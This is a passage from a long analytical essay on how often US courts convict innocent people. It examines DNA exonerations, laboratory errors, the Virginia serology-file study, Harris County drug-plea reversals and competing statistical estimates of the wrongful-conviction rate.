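Samples also disappear. The Innocence Project reviewed the cases it closed between 2004 and June 2015 and found that 29 per cent ended because the evidence was lost or destroyed. These were cases in which lawyers had hoped to use DNA, so the rate for old convictions in general could be higher or lower. Sandra Hemme, who had confessed to a Missouri murder while heavily medicated in a psychiatric hospital, asked for a test and learned that virtually all the physical evidence was gone. The Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes how her lawyers instead found that the state had withheld evidence against a police officer. She was exonerated in 2024 after 43 years in prison. Some samples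 survive by luck, as in Virginia, where a laboratory analyst had taped swabs and scraps of cloth into her case files.

As a rough illustration, if one serious case in ten had usable material and three in ten of those samples later disappeared, only seven convictions in a hundred could still be tested. Testing a client's case has typically cost the Innocence Project between $5,000 and $50,000. Prisoners also need legal access to the sample. In *DNA Laws and the Pursuit of Racial Justice*, d'Este and Yuchtman (2026) find that state laws granting this access increased DNA exonerations.

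A sample that gives no result in one test may give one later with a better method, as Dotson's did. But testing uses up material, so lawyers with a tiny stain may have to choose between testing it now and waiting for methods to improve.

### Mistakes in DNA work

DNA evidence can also help convict an innocent person. At Josiah Sutton's 1999 rape trial in Houston, a police laboratory analyst testified that his DNA matched evidence from the crime. Sutton went to prison, and in 2003 a retest excluded him as the source.

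Mixtures often cause trouble because the analyst has to work out which numbers belong to which person. In 2013 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, sent 108 laboratories data from a mock mixture of several people's DNA. About seven in ten wrongly included someone who had contributed nothing. An exclusion can also be wrong if the prisoner left so little DNA that the test missed some of his numbers.

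Contamination can put the wrong person's DNA in a sample. In 2011 English police charged Adam Scott with a rape in Manchester after a private laboratory reused a plastic tray that had held his saliva. He spent months in custody, although phone records placed him in Plymouth, hundreds of kilometres away. Contamination can also wrongly exclude the culprit if their DNA has decayed and the only readable profile comes from a technician or another case. Laboratories guard against contamination by running blank samples and keeping DNA profiles of their staff.

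Deliberate misconduct is harder to notice. In 2024 an internal investigation in Colorado found that a state DNA analyst had altered or omitted data in hundreds of cases. A second laboratory can usually correct such errors if some of the original sample remains. In the worked example, all these problems raise the chance of excluding a guilty man above zero or lower the chance of excluding an innocent one below 100 per cent. When the sample plainly came from the culprit, laboratory error may be the main remaining reason to doubt an exclusion.

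### Finding out whose DNA it was

An exclusion is much more convincing when investigators can name the person who left the sample. King explains in *Resolve Forensics and Forensic Investigative Genetic Genealogy (FIGG)* that ordinary profiling needs a known profile for comparison. Investigators can search CODIS, the FBI's system of DNA databases, but this works only if it already contains a profile from the culprit or a previous crime scene. By 2018 the Innocence Project knew of 180 people cleared by DNA whose cases had led to the real culprit, about half of its total at the time. In 137 cases the name came from a database search that had not started with a suspect.

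Genetic genealogy can find a culprit who is not in a police database. A laboratory reads far more DNA markers than those databases use and uploads the result to genealogy websites, where some members allow comparisons with crime-scene samples. The matches are usually distant relatives of the culprit. Researchers build family trees from them until they reach someone of the right age who was in the right place, and a direct DNA comparison then confirms or rules out that person.

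Lawyers for Robert Bintz gave his case to a genealogy team at Ramapo College in New Jersey in 2023. Within two days the team traced the sample to three brothers. One of them, William Hendricks, had a rape conviction and had left prison seven months before Lison's murder. He had died in 2000, so investigators exhumed his body in 2024, and his DNA matched the blood and the semen. His fingerprints also matched prints on a cigar box from the bar. Prosecutors then joined the request to free the Bintz brothers, who were the third and fourth people cleared with the help of genetic genealogy.

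In the worked example, an exclusion from a doubtful sample left the odds of guilt at 5.7 to 1. If a discovery like this were 50 times more probable when the convicted man was innocent than when he was guilty, the odds would fall to about 0.11 to 1, a 10 per cent probability of guilt. That factor of 50 would be smaller if there were reason to think the two men had acted together.

Genealogy may be able to help in many more cases. Dowdeswell (2026), in *IGG and the Identification of True Perpetrators in Wrongful Convictions*, provides a dataset based on the Registry's DNA exonerations through the end of 2025. It records whether the true perpetrator was identified, the year of identification, the type of sample where known, and whether the identification came from CODIS, a comparison with a known suspect or genealogy. Researchers can use it to see how often each method succeeds and which exonerations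 still have no identified perpetrator.

### Testing before trial

Police now test DNA early in an investigation, when it can prevent a wrongful conviction. In a 1995 study by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, FBI laboratories excluded the suspect in more than a quarter of 10,060 cases, according to the Innocence Project. Many of those suspects would never have been convicted, and some samples may have had nothing to do with the crime. Even so, police seem to have often suspected the wrong person before they had a DNA result, a check that was not available before the late 1980s.

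Early testing also leaves fewer verdicts for DNA to overturn. In 1989, some recent convictions had useful samples that nobody had tested. Gross and Shaffer write that by about 2009 very few recent convictions did. DNA exonerations increasingly came from old convictions, and the average time from conviction to DNA exoneration rose from 6.9 years in 1989–1993 to 21 years in 2007–2011 for rape, and from 6.8 to 17.9 years for murder.

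Testing DNA before trial could lower the share of wrongful convictions that officials later find, even as courts make fewer of them. Suppose there were 100 wrongful convictions in a year before DNA testing, and 20 of the cases had usable samples. If tests later exposed ten of those 20, and other evidence exposed two of the remaining 80, officials would have found 12 per cent of the errors. If police had instead tested all 20 samples before trial and cleared those suspects, there would have been 80 wrongful convictions, of which officials would have found two, or 2.5 per cent. The second outcome is clearly better, although it looks worse when measured by the share of errors corrected.

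The annual number of DNA exonerations seems to have levelled off so far. Gross and Shaffer counted two in 1989 and an average of 21 a year from 2000 to 2010, with a peak of 30 in 2009. The Innocence Project's *Exonerations in 2017* reported 17 for that year, and the ABA Journal reported 19 for 2020. The Registry's cumulative total grew from 459 at the end of 2017 to 606 by early 2025, or about 21 a year, though some of the additions were older cases it had missed.

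DNA's share of exonerations has fallen because exonerations without DNA evidence have grown faster. DNA played a part in 40 per cent of exonerations from 2000 to 2010, but in only about one in six of the 3,754 exonerations since 1989 that the National Registry of Exonerations' *All Graphs* (2025) lists. The Wilson Center counts fewer DNA exonerations, 455, partly because the Registry includes cases in which DNA was only a contributing factor.

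DNA has been most useful in adult sexual assault cases, but these now account for very few exonerations. The National Registry of Exonerations (2024) counted ten in 2023, and its next annual report counted four in 2024. Exonerations of all kinds fell to 97 in 2025, the lowest initial count since 2013, though the number will rise as the Registry learns of more cases (Registry report, quoted in Levy's *April 14*, 2026). DNA tests still clear people convicted long ago. An Oklahoma court sentenced William Jamerson to 34 years for rape and robbery in 1991, and he was exonerated in 2025 after a test excluded him as the rapist (National Registry of Exonerations, 2025).

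## What share of wrongful convictions is ever discovered?

A prisoner or a lawyer usually has to ask for a DNA test on an old sample, so most DNA exonerations come from cases where somebody already suspected a mistake. This is one reason we can't work out from a list of exonerations how often courts convict innocent people. If w is the share of convictions that are wrong and F, as before, is the share of those that officials ever find, then exonerations divided by convictions equals w × F. One exoneration per thousand convictions could mean that one conviction in a thousand is wrong and officials find them all, or that one in ten is wrong and they find 1 per cent of them.

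Exoneration rates could differ between crimes because some convictions are more often wrong or because their errors are more often discovered. The law professor Paul Cassell, in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate* (2018), cites Gross's calculation that death sentences led to exoneration 210 times as often as robbery convictions, and rape convictions 8.5 times as often. Capital cases may go wrong more often because police are under great pressure to solve murders, but they also get far more attention from lawyers and judges afterwards. To estimate how often convictions are wrong, researchers need a set of convictions that somebody checked whether or not the prisoner claimed to be innocent.

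### Mary Jane Burton's files

Virginia has such a set because of how Mary Jane Burton, a serologist at the state crime laboratory, kept her files. She tested blood and semen for markers such as blood group. From 1973 to 1987, she and colleagues she had trained attached leftover swabs and scraps of cloth to the worksheets in their files. The laboratory normally returned evidence to the police, and the state later destroyed nearly all of it, but the files stayed in storage. In 2001 the laboratory's director opened one at the Innocence Project's request and found swabs from a 1982 rape. DNA from the swabs excluded Marvin Anderson, who had gone to prison for the rape.

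Two more exonerations followed, and in 2004 Governor Mark Warner ordered a review of a random tenth of the files. The review cleared another three men, so he ordered a search of the rest. The Virginia State Crime Commission's *Virginia Post-Conviction DNA Testing Program and Notification Project* (2019) reports that staff went through about 534,000 files and found biological material in 3,051, fewer than 1 per cent. Laboratories eventually tested samples from 860 cases involving 969 convicted people.

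In *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction*, Roman, Walsh and colleagues (2012) analysed 715 of these convictions, all for murder or sexual assault, for the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington. They put each into one of four categories.

| Outcome | Meaning | All convictions | Convictions involving sexual assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate | No usable DNA profile, or nothing to compare it with | 465 | 195 |
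| Inculpatory | The DNA strengthens the case against the convicted person | 194 | 187 |
| Exculpatory but insufficient | The DNA excludes the person, but other facts mean that this does not support a claim of innocence | 18 | 7 |
| Exculpatory and supportive of exoneration | The DNA excludes the person and supports a claim of innocence | 38 | 33 |

The 38 convictions in the last category are 5 per cent of the total, but that percentage is calculated as if every indeterminate case were a correct conviction. The main problem was murders without a sexual assault, where tests gave an answer in only 23 of 293 cases. Among convictions involving sexual assault, the last category made up 8 per cent of all cases and 15 per cent of those with an answer. The researchers were wary of all these figures because they had worked almost entirely from laboratory files, which often didn't record how a stain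 related to the crime.

Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017) then looked for the court records. *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions* reports that they found detailed files for 432 of the convictions and partial ones for another 131. Five researchers separately reviewed each exclusion for which they had new information, then agreed on a category. In one rape case, the laboratory file had suggested that the convicted man was innocent. The court file showed that his co-defendant had testified that both men took part, that the convicted man had confessed to attempted rape, and that a urologist thought he might have been impotent at the time. The researchers moved his case to the "insufficient" category. They did not change the category of another man, who had pleaded guilty to statutory rape, but whose file showed that he had at first denied any contact with the victim and that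 she had been unsure when she picked him out of a line-up.

They report downgrading 14 convictions in this way, although their totals imply 12, and upgrading none. They also added five exonerations from the earliest tests, because the laboratory files had not been available in 2012. This gave them 430 convictions involving sexual assault, of which 231 had a usable DNA result. In 29 of the 231, or 12.6 per cent, the result supported a claim of wrongful conviction.

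The 231 cases were not quite typical of the 430, because tests worked more often on newer samples than on older ones, and more often in rape cases than in murder cases. Walsh and colleagues corrected for this with inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to results from the kinds of case where tests seldom work. For example, if half of the rapes but only a quarter of the rape-murders gave a result, each rape result would count as two cases and each rape-murder result as four. The weighted estimate was 11.6 per cent.

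### Can we trust the Virginia estimate?

With only 231 cases, the estimate has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Walsh and colleagues call it an upper bound, because some of the 29 may be guilty. They never found court records for seven of the convictions they left in the last category. If those records had led to downgrades as often as the others did, about three of the seven would drop out, and the unweighted figure would be about 11 per cent.

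Adding the five exonerations may also have inflated the figure. The researchers said they knew of no other early tests that belonged in the data, but according to the Virginia State Crime Commission, the random review of 2004 covered 31 cases, and in 16 of them the test could not exclude the suspect. Counting the early exonerations but not the early results that pointed towards guilt biases the estimate upwards. The effect is modest, since the figure without the five is 24 out of 226, or 10.6 per cent.

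It is harder to know how typical the files were. The main reason to think the sample is fair is that the laboratory assigned cases to its serologists at random. Gross (2017), in *New Study Estimates Rate of False Convictions at 11.6%*, points out that police may have obtained many convictions without sending the laboratory anything, and that those convictions may have been wrong less often. Cassell suspects that serologists kept samples mainly in disputed cases, where they expected to testify. He also asked for names so that he could check the 29 cases, but confidentiality rules prevented the researchers from sharing them. But he accepts that the study may understate the error rate at trial, since it seems to include guilty pleas.

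Burton's conduct raises another doubt. Axios' *Virginia crime lab scientist who was hailed as a hero faces allegations* (2023) reports that a podcast investigation uncovered allegations that she altered evidence to help police and prosecutors. If she did, her work may have caused some of the wrongful convictions that her files later exposed. Her cases would then contain more errors than other serologists' cases, and random assignment would not correct for that.

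The researchers cautiously argue that the result may apply to other states, because the share of felony cases that Virginia courts dismissed in 1985 did not differ significantly from the share elsewhere. This is thin support, since dismissal rates are a poor guide to how often convictions are wrong. The estimate is also for rape convictions from a time when a victim's identification often decided the case and no DNA test could contradict it. Gross thinks the estimate may be too high even for those convictions, but sees it as adding to a consensus that 1 to 5 per cent of convictions for serious felonies are wrong.

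### What happened to the men whom DNA excluded

The Virginia project also offers rare evidence about F, because the state knew whom the tests had excluded. The Virginia State Crime Commission reports that DNA excluded 84 of the 969 convicted people. By mid-2020 officials had exonerated 13 men through the whole project, six of them because of tests done before the full search began. The main round of testing therefore led to seven exonerations, or one for every 12 people excluded.

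The commission stresses that "eliminated" is a scientific term and doesn't mean "exonerated". In the Urban Institute's data, about half of the exclusions supported a claim of innocence. If the same was true of the 84, about 42 had a good claim, and officials had cleared seven of them, or one in six. Even counting all 13 exonerations, the share would be under a third. This calculation is rough, but it comes from a state that searched half a million files and paid for the tests.

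Some of the shortfall came from how the state passed on the results. The laboratory sent them to the police and the local prosecutor, but to the convicted person only on request. The commission's staff did most of the tracing, but they did not learn the results until 2015, so for years they could not look for the excluded people first. They eventually notified 64 of the 84, and another 18 had died. A notified man still needed a pardon or a court order to clear his name.

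### Guilty pleas in Harris County

DNA is little help in finding wrongful convictions among people who plead guilty to lesser crimes, but a laboratory backlog in Houston exposed some of them. On 7 April 2014 Houston police arrested Harold Monroe after a field test, a quick chemical test done at the scene, indicated that he was carrying cocaine. He pleaded guilty three days later and got 90 days in jail. On 16 April the police laboratory tested the substance properly and found no illegal drug. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, the report went unnoticed for months, as did hundreds like it.

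According to the National Registry of Exonerations' *Exonerations in 2016*, the errors came to light after Inger Chandler, a prosecutor newly in charge of reviewing old convictions in Harris County, noticed a steady trickle of reports of such errors in early 2014 and started working through the backlog. Field tests had misled police in 94 of the county's 140 drug exonerations up to then. In the other 46, officers had mistaken some other powder, pill or cigarette for a drug.

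Many of these people had good reason to plead guilty. Those who could not afford bail faced months in jail awaiting trial, and years in prison if they lost. Someone who had heard that the field test was positive would expect to lose. Some probably believed they were carrying drugs and so had no reason to claim innocence. Nobody would have found the mistake in their cases if the laboratory had followed the usual practice of not testing after a guilty plea.

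The Registry's reports give different exoneration totals for Harris County. The 2016 report credits Chandler's section with 126 drug exonerations and the whole county with 140. *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States 2022* (Gross, Possley and colleagues) attributes 157 exonerations to the practice of testing after guilty pleas. The Registry's report for 2024 gives a total of "nearly 200" people cleared in the four years up to 2016, which is hard to reconcile with either earlier report. The 157 figure seems the most reliable because it is an exact count of a defined group.

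Even these errors, which a laboratory report had already proved, often went uncorrected. In March 2016 Chandler said that just under 200 convictions with a negative laboratory report still had to be reversed, and that her office was trying to locate the defendants (Medill on the Hill's *Texas county highlights U.S. plea bargaining problem* (2016)). The Registry had already counted 75 of the section's 157 drug exonerations in 2014 and 2015, so at most 82 came later, fewer than half the number she said still had to be reversed.

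Harris County's figures show how much the number of known wrongful convictions depends on whether anyone looks for them. They don't provide an error rate, because the Registry doesn't say how many drug pleas the laboratory checked. After reading about Houston, prosecutors in Multnomah County, Oregon, reviewed their own drug pleas since 2010 and found five wrongful convictions. The Registry knew of no other office that systematically tested drugs after a guilty plea. It also notes that no such test exists for someone who pleads guilty to trespassing or a minor assault to get out of jail.

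### Scalia's 0.027 per cent

The error rate that Scalia quoted in *Kansas v. Marsh* came from Joshua Marquis, an Oregon prosecutor. Marquis started with 340 exonerations that Gross and his colleagues had counted from 1989 to 2003. He supposed that the true number of innocent people was more than ten times higher, about 4,000, and divided by the roughly 15 million felony convictions of those years:

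4,000 ÷ 15,000,000 = 0.027 per cent

The choice of ten is a guess at F, the quantity in dispute. If officials find one in a hundred wrongful convictions rather than one in ten, the error rate is ten times higher.

Roman and colleagues also object that the two numbers describe different crimes. About 95 per cent of the known wrongful convictions were for murder or sexual assault, but those crimes are a small part of all felony convictions. Suppose, for illustration, that they account for 2 per cent, or 300,000 of the 15 million. Then 95 per cent of Marquis's 4,000 innocent people would be in that group, giving it an error rate of about 1.3 per cent. Marquis's calculation gives a low rate mainly because it assumes that courts made almost no mistakes in the other 14.7 million cases, where hardly anyone had looked for them.

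### Risinger's 3.3 per cent and Cassell's 0.031 per cent

Michael Risinger, another law professor, avoided this mismatch by studying only death sentences for rape-murder in the 1980s. He compared the 11 people cleared by DNA with the number of convictions in which DNA could have cleared an innocent person. This gave a wrongful conviction rate of 3.3 per cent, and he thought 5 per cent a generous maximum. A later study similarly estimated that at least 4.1 per cent of people sentenced to death are innocent. But because Risinger's figure rests on only 11 exonerations, the true rate could be anywhere between about 2 and 6 per cent, given chance variation alone.

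Most convictions are not for capital rape-murder, and most follow guilty pleas. Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan adjusted for the pleas. They assumed that 5 per cent of convictions at trial were wrong and that 16 of every 100 convictions came from trials, which gives 0.8 wrongful convictions per 100. To estimate the wrongful guilty pleas, they used Garrett's 200 DNA cases, in which nine people had pleaded guilty and 191 had gone to trial. They multiplied 0.8 by 9/191 and got 0.04, which brought their estimate to 0.84 per cent of all convictions.

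Cassell uses the same method for violent crimes but starts from Risinger's 3.3 per cent and reduces it sharply. About three-quarters of arrests for violent crime are for aggravated assault, and the victim can often name the attacker immediately. In one Kansas sample, police solved 94 per cent of these assaults from the initial identification. In many other cases, such as a killing in a quarrel, the defendant admits the act and disputes only his state of mind or who started it. Cassell adds that DNA testing now clears suspects who would once have gone to trial. His estimate of 0.031 per cent, with a range of 0.016 to 0.062 per cent, is very close to Scalia's figure.

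An error rate for capital rape-murder doesn't carry over to assaults such as bar fights. Robbery is a reasonable comparison because, like assault, it rarely leaves DNA. Assaults produce far more arrests than robberies but slightly fewer exonerations. This could mean that courts make fewer mistakes about assaults, although people convicted of robbery tend to get longer sentences and so have more reason to keep contesting their convictions.

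But a victim who knows the attacker can still lie about what happened. The National Registry of Exonerations found perjury or a false accusation in 72 per cent of the exonerations of 2024, and mistaken identification in only 26 per cent. Cassell also leaves out murder convictions in which the jury correctly identified the killer but may have been wrong about whether the killing was in self-defence.

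The adjustment for guilty pleas is also doubtful. DNA exonerations include few guilty pleas partly because people who plead guilty seldom get a DNA test. Of the 149 exonerations that the Registry first counted for 2015, when Harris County was clearing its backlog, 65 followed guilty pleas. Using that ratio instead of Garrett's raises Allen and Laudan's total from 0.84 to 1.4 per cent. Harris County's cases are no more typical than Garrett's, but the estimate depends heavily on which exonerations are used to calculate the ratio.

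We can also check Cassell's figure against the exonerations on record. If a fifth of the million or so felony convictions each year are for violent crimes, his central estimate implies 62 wrongful convictions a year. Gross and colleagues list 2,320 exonerations for murder, sex crimes, robbery and other violence between 1989 and August 2022, or about 69 a year. If Cassell's central estimate had held over that whole period, officials would have exonerated more people than the courts had wrongly convicted. He could reply that his figure describes present-day convictions, after DNA testing, and that some people on the Registry's list are guilty. Even so, his estimate would require officials to have found nearly every mistake, which the Virginia and Houston cases make hard to believe.

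### Estimates from prisoners' claims

Another approach is to count the people who claim to be innocent. A public commission in North Carolina investigates such claims and can send cases back to court. George Thomas studied its first ten years in *Where Have All the Innocents Gone*, a reply to Cassell. About 160,000 prisoners could have applied, and the commission closed 1,946 claims and exonerated ten people. The error rate was 0.006 per cent if the commission found every innocent prisoner, and 1.2 per cent if every innocent prisoner applied and every claim was true.

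Thomas narrows this to between 0.125 and 0.5 per cent, after allowing for guilty people who apply in the hope of release and compensation. Among the 160,000 prisoners, that range would mean 200 to 800 innocent people, of whom the commission cleared ten. Cassell's *Jurisdiction-Specific Wrongful Conviction Rates* (2018) reworks the North Carolina numbers and adds figures for Utah. Thomas and Cassell disagree about the exact rate, but both think it is far below the 3 to 5 per cent that other scholars have suggested.

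The upper limit of 1.2 per cent holds only if guilty people who apply outnumber innocent people who don't. Thomas is confident that they do, and he may be right about prisoners with long sentences. But an innocent person with a short sentence might be free before the commission reached the case. In Houston, prosecutors had to seek out many of the wrongly convicted.

Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway (2018), in *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners*, asked state prisoners anonymously whether they had been involved in the crime that put them in prison. An anonymous answer can't get anyone released, so prisoners had less reason to lie than they would in an appeal. The researchers also checked what answers they could against official records to see how honest the prisoners had been. They estimated that about 6 per cent of the convictions were wrongful. The estimate includes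 people whom an innocence commission would never hear from, but nobody can check the claims of innocence, and some guilty people may deny a crime even to themselves.

### Known exonerations and estimated errors

Gross uses an error rate of 2 per cent as a cautious example. American courts convict about a million people of felonies each year, so that rate would mean 20,000 wrongful convictions a year, or 720,000 from 1989 through 2024. The Registry lists 3,646 exonerations for that period, which would be about one for every 200 wrongful convictions. The next table shows how this ratio changes with the assumed error rate.

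| Assumed error rate | Wrongful felony convictions, 1989–2024 | Exonerations as a share of these |
|---|---|---|
| 0.027% (Scalia) | 9,720 | 38% |
| 0.5% (top of Thomas's range) | 180,000 | 2% |
| 2% (Gross's example) | 720,000 | 0.5% |

Even at Scalia's rate, officials would have missed more than six in every ten wrongful convictions. But none of these percentages is a good measure of F. Some of those exonerated were convicted before 1989, and some people convicted recently will be exonerated later. More importantly, the table has the same flaw that Roman and colleagues criticise in Scalia's figure. Its exonerations are mostly for murder, rape and other serious crimes, while its convictions include every drug, theft and fraud case. The ratio of one in 200 is therefore a very poor guide to the case of an innocent person serving life for murder.

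Comparing within a single crime is fairer. Gross and colleagues estimate, from the error rate for death sentences, that courts have wrongly convicted at least several thousand people of murder in the past 40 years. By March 2025 the National Registry of Exonerations had recorded 1,410 murder exonerations. If the true number of wrongful convictions is 5,000, these exonerations make up about 28 per cent of them, and if it is 10,000, about 14 per cent. Both shares are far higher than one in 200, as one would expect for a crime with long sentences and determined lawyers. The share is probably close to zero for people who plead guilty to drug possession when no laboratory ever tests the substance.

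## Does time bring errors to light, or must someone look?

Officials may find a larger share of wrongful convictions for murder than for other crimes because long sentences leave more time for the truth to come out, or because lawyers work harder on murder cases. Death sentences help separate the two explanations because courts eventually reduce most of them to life imprisonment, and the prisoner then stays in prison with much less legal help.

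### What happened to 7,482 people on death row

In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) followed the 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death from 1973 through 2004. The table shows what had happened to them by the end of 2004.

| Status | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% |
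| Off death row but not exonerated | 2,675 | 35.8% |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% |
| Died on death row from other causes | 298 | 4.0% |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% |

The 1.6 per cent figure underestimates how many were innocent. Many of those still on death row had arrived only a year or two earlier, while capital exonerations took ten years on average. More than a third of the group had moved to ordinary prison sentences, after which the search for errors mostly stops.

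To measure the effect of that move, the researchers checked when the successful legal proceedings began. In 107 of the 117 cases, they began while the prisoner still faced execution. The researchers then used a Cox model to compare prisoners who still faced execution with those who no longer did, at the same number of years after conviction. The second group won exoneration at about one eighth the rate of the first (0.131 times). Because proceedings began later in only ten cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.064 to 0.266, but even the top of that range means that the rate fell by almost three-quarters.

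Suppose that an innocent prisoner has an 8 per cent chance of exoneration each year on death row, but a 1 per cent chance when serving life. After 20 years, officials would have cleared 81 per cent of the innocent people on death row but only 18 per cent of those serving life, although both groups had waited equally long.

Lost attention may not explain the whole drop. If courts cleared most innocent people while they were on death row and resentenced mainly guilty ones, later exonerations would be rare however hard anyone looked. Gross and colleagues think the opposite is more likely, because judges and governors who doubt a prisoner's guilt often reduce the sentence instead of overturning the conviction, though their evidence is largely anecdotal.

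The way the researchers sorted cases also makes the drop look somewhat larger. A Louisiana court sentenced John Thompson to death in 1985. In 2001 he asked for a new trial because of new evidence, but the court only reduced his sentence to life imprisonment. He appealed and was acquitted in 2003. The researchers counted this as an exoneration under threat of execution because the proceedings had begun while he was on death row. That choice is reasonable, but it adds to the death-row count an exoneration that came two years after he had left death row.

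### How the 4.1 per cent estimate works

The researchers next asked how many prisoners would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed on death row indefinitely. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to follow patients who join a study at different times and sometimes drop out. The event they tracked was exoneration, rather than death as in many medical studies, and they counted a reduced sentence as the equivalent of a treatment that makes the event less likely.

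Suppose that 100 people arrive on death row. One wins exoneration in the first ten years, and at the end of that time 49 others move to life sentences. One of the remaining 50 wins exoneration in the next ten years. A simple count gives two exonerations in 100, or 2 per cent. But the chance of going without exoneration was 99 in 100 in the first decade and 49 in 50 in the second, and the chance of going without it in both is:

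0.99 × 0.98 = 0.970

So a prisoner who stayed on death row for all 20 years would have about a 3 per cent chance of exoneration. The calculation counts the 49 who left only for the time they were there, and assumes that if they had stayed, they would have been exonerated at the same rate as those who did.

Gross and colleagues repeated this step at every exoneration in their data, which is called the Kaplan–Meier method. They found that a prisoner who remained under threat of execution for 21.4 years had a 4.1 per cent chance of exoneration, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. They consider this a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent, since it assumes that all 216 people who remained under threat longer without being cleared were guilty.

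The assumption about people who leave is the most doubtful part. Executed prisoners are probably less likely to be innocent than those who remain, because courts and governors look hardest as an execution approaches. Resentenced prisoners may be more likely to be innocent. To test how much this matters, the researchers calculated that within 21.4 years a prisoner had a 2.2 per cent chance of exoneration under threat of execution, a 23.8 per cent chance of execution and a 48.3 per cent chance of resentencing. They then supposed that no executed prisoner would ever have won exoneration, and that resentenced prisoners, had they stayed, would have had twice the 2.2 per cent chance:

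2.2% + (2 × 2.2% × 0.483) = 4.3%

Their own answer is 4.4 per cent, presumably because they used unrounded figures. The estimate would be 4.1 per cent if resentenced prisoners had a 3.9 per cent chance of being innocent, slightly below the estimate for the whole group. The result therefore does not depend on resentenced prisoners being unusually likely to be innocent. If their chance were only 2.2 per cent, the estimate would be 3.3 per cent, and if none were innocent, it would be 2.2 per cent.

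Some of the 117 may also be guilty. The study counted official decisions that a person was no longer legally culpable. This is a looser test than the Registry's and could include people like Jeremy Sheets, whose release was not based on new evidence of innocence. If a tenth of the 117 were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7 per cent, and if a fifth were, to 3.3 per cent. By the same proportion, it would still be about 2 per cent if half were guilty.

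These figures also give a rough value for F, the share of wrongful convictions that officials find. If 4.1 per cent of the 7,482 were innocent, that is 307 people. Officials had cleared 117 of them, or 38 per cent, by the end of 2004. Gross and colleagues concluded in 2014 that most innocent people sentenced to death had not been exonerated. The pace of exonerations has risen over the long run. Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence By the Numbers* (2019) gives an average of 3.03 a year from 1973 to 1999 and 4.29 a year from 2000 to 2020. The Center's total has since reached 200. If all 200 belonged to the group in the study, officials would have found about 65 per cent of the 307. Given the confidence interval, the share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all, though it would be lower if 4.1 per cent is an underestimate, as the researchers believe.

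American lawyers look hardest for errors in death row cases, so F should be lower for other prisoners. Fewer than half of defendants convicted of capital murder are sentenced to death. The share was 49 per cent in a Missouri study, 31 per cent in New Jersey and 29 per cent in Philadelphia. In interviews with jurors, lingering doubt about guilt was the best predictor of a life sentence. Innocent people should therefore be more common among prisoners sentenced to life than among those sentenced to death, but they get less help to prove their innocence.

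The search for errors almost stops once a prisoner is executed. If executed prisoners were innocent at the same rate as the whole group studied, the United States would have executed more than 50 innocent people in the 35 years before the study. Gross and colleagues think the true number is lower but call it "all but certain" that several of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 were innocent. The list they used included no one exonerated after execution.

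### Who finds the errors

Outside death row, finding errors is increasingly the work of professional exonerators, meaning innocence organisations and the conviction integrity units in which prosecutors re-examine their own office's old cases. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, they took part in 93 (63 per cent) of the 147 exonerations it first recorded for 2024. Innocence organisations worked on 53 and integrity units on 62, including 22 that they worked on together.

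Much of the growth in exonerations since 1989 seems to come from the work of professional exonerators. The number of exonerations without them has stayed fairly steady over that time, apart from a few spikes around 2000. If they mostly took cases that other lawyers would have won anyway, that number should have fallen as they expanded. They may sometimes take such cases, and the Registry says it cannot tell how often.

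Somebody often has to look for errors because officials have hidden the evidence. In its report on 2025, the Registry found official misconduct in 70 of 97 exonerations (quoted in Levy 2026, *National Registry*). In 55 of them, officials had failed to disclose evidence that favoured the defence. Such evidence can stay in a police file for decades until a lawyer obtains the file.

Chance still exposes some errors. A Minnesota court convicted Sherman Townsend of burglary in 1998 after a man in the neighbourhood said he had seen Townsend run from the house. Townsend later met the man in prison, and the man admitted that he was the burglar and had named Townsend to mislead the police. Townsend left prison in 2007 after an investigation, but the state did not pardon him until July 2025.

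A county can have a conviction integrity unit and still not find its errors. New York Focus (2025) examined 17 county units in New York and found that nearly half had never supported an exoneration. Brooklyn's had supported 42, Manhattan's 17, Queens's 12 and the Bronx's 10. The differences partly reflect how many people each county convicts, but the units also set their own standards. New York Focus found that the units usually rejected the applicants it had identified, either without a review or after an investigation but without an explanation.

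Rejection by a conviction integrity unit is also weak evidence of guilt. In New York, 27 prisoners were exonerated after such a rejection, according to Prison Legal News' *Rejected by Conviction Integrity Unit, 27 New York Prisoners Exonerated Anyway* (2025). Chicago's unit passed over at least 21 people who were later exonerated of murder, according to Hinkel's *Exonerations Grind to a Halt Under Chicago’s New Prosecutor* (2025). *The Indelible Flaws of Conviction Integrity Units*, a law review article, argues that prosecutors who police their own office are prone to bias and that a unit's work can change with its leadership.

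The largest totals of cleared convictions often come from one discovery about the police. Brooklyn's unit had cleared more than 500 people by October 2025, according to Brooklyn DA's *Post-Conviction Justice Bureau*. Only 41 of them were cleared after long investigations of their cases. The other 468 convictions had relied on 14 police officers accused of misconduct. Once prosecutors stop trusting an officer, they can drop many cases without establishing what happened in each, so some of those people may be guilty.

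### Why exonerations fell in 2025

The first count of exonerations for 2025, from April 2026, was 97. The count for 2024 was originally 147, but the National Registry of Exonerations has since raised it to 158. Higgins, a reporter for the New York news site Gothamist, put the fall from the 2022 peak to 2025 at more than 60 per cent.

Much of that fall came from the end of an unusual run of drug cases. In 2022 the Registry counted 105 drug exonerations, 99 of them in Chicago's Cook County, where Sergeant Ronald Watts and his officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. But drug cases cannot explain all of the decline since 2024. The first count for 2024 included 124 exonerations for other crimes. The total for 2025 was 97, so exonerations for other crimes fell by more than a fifth even if none of the 97 was a drug case.

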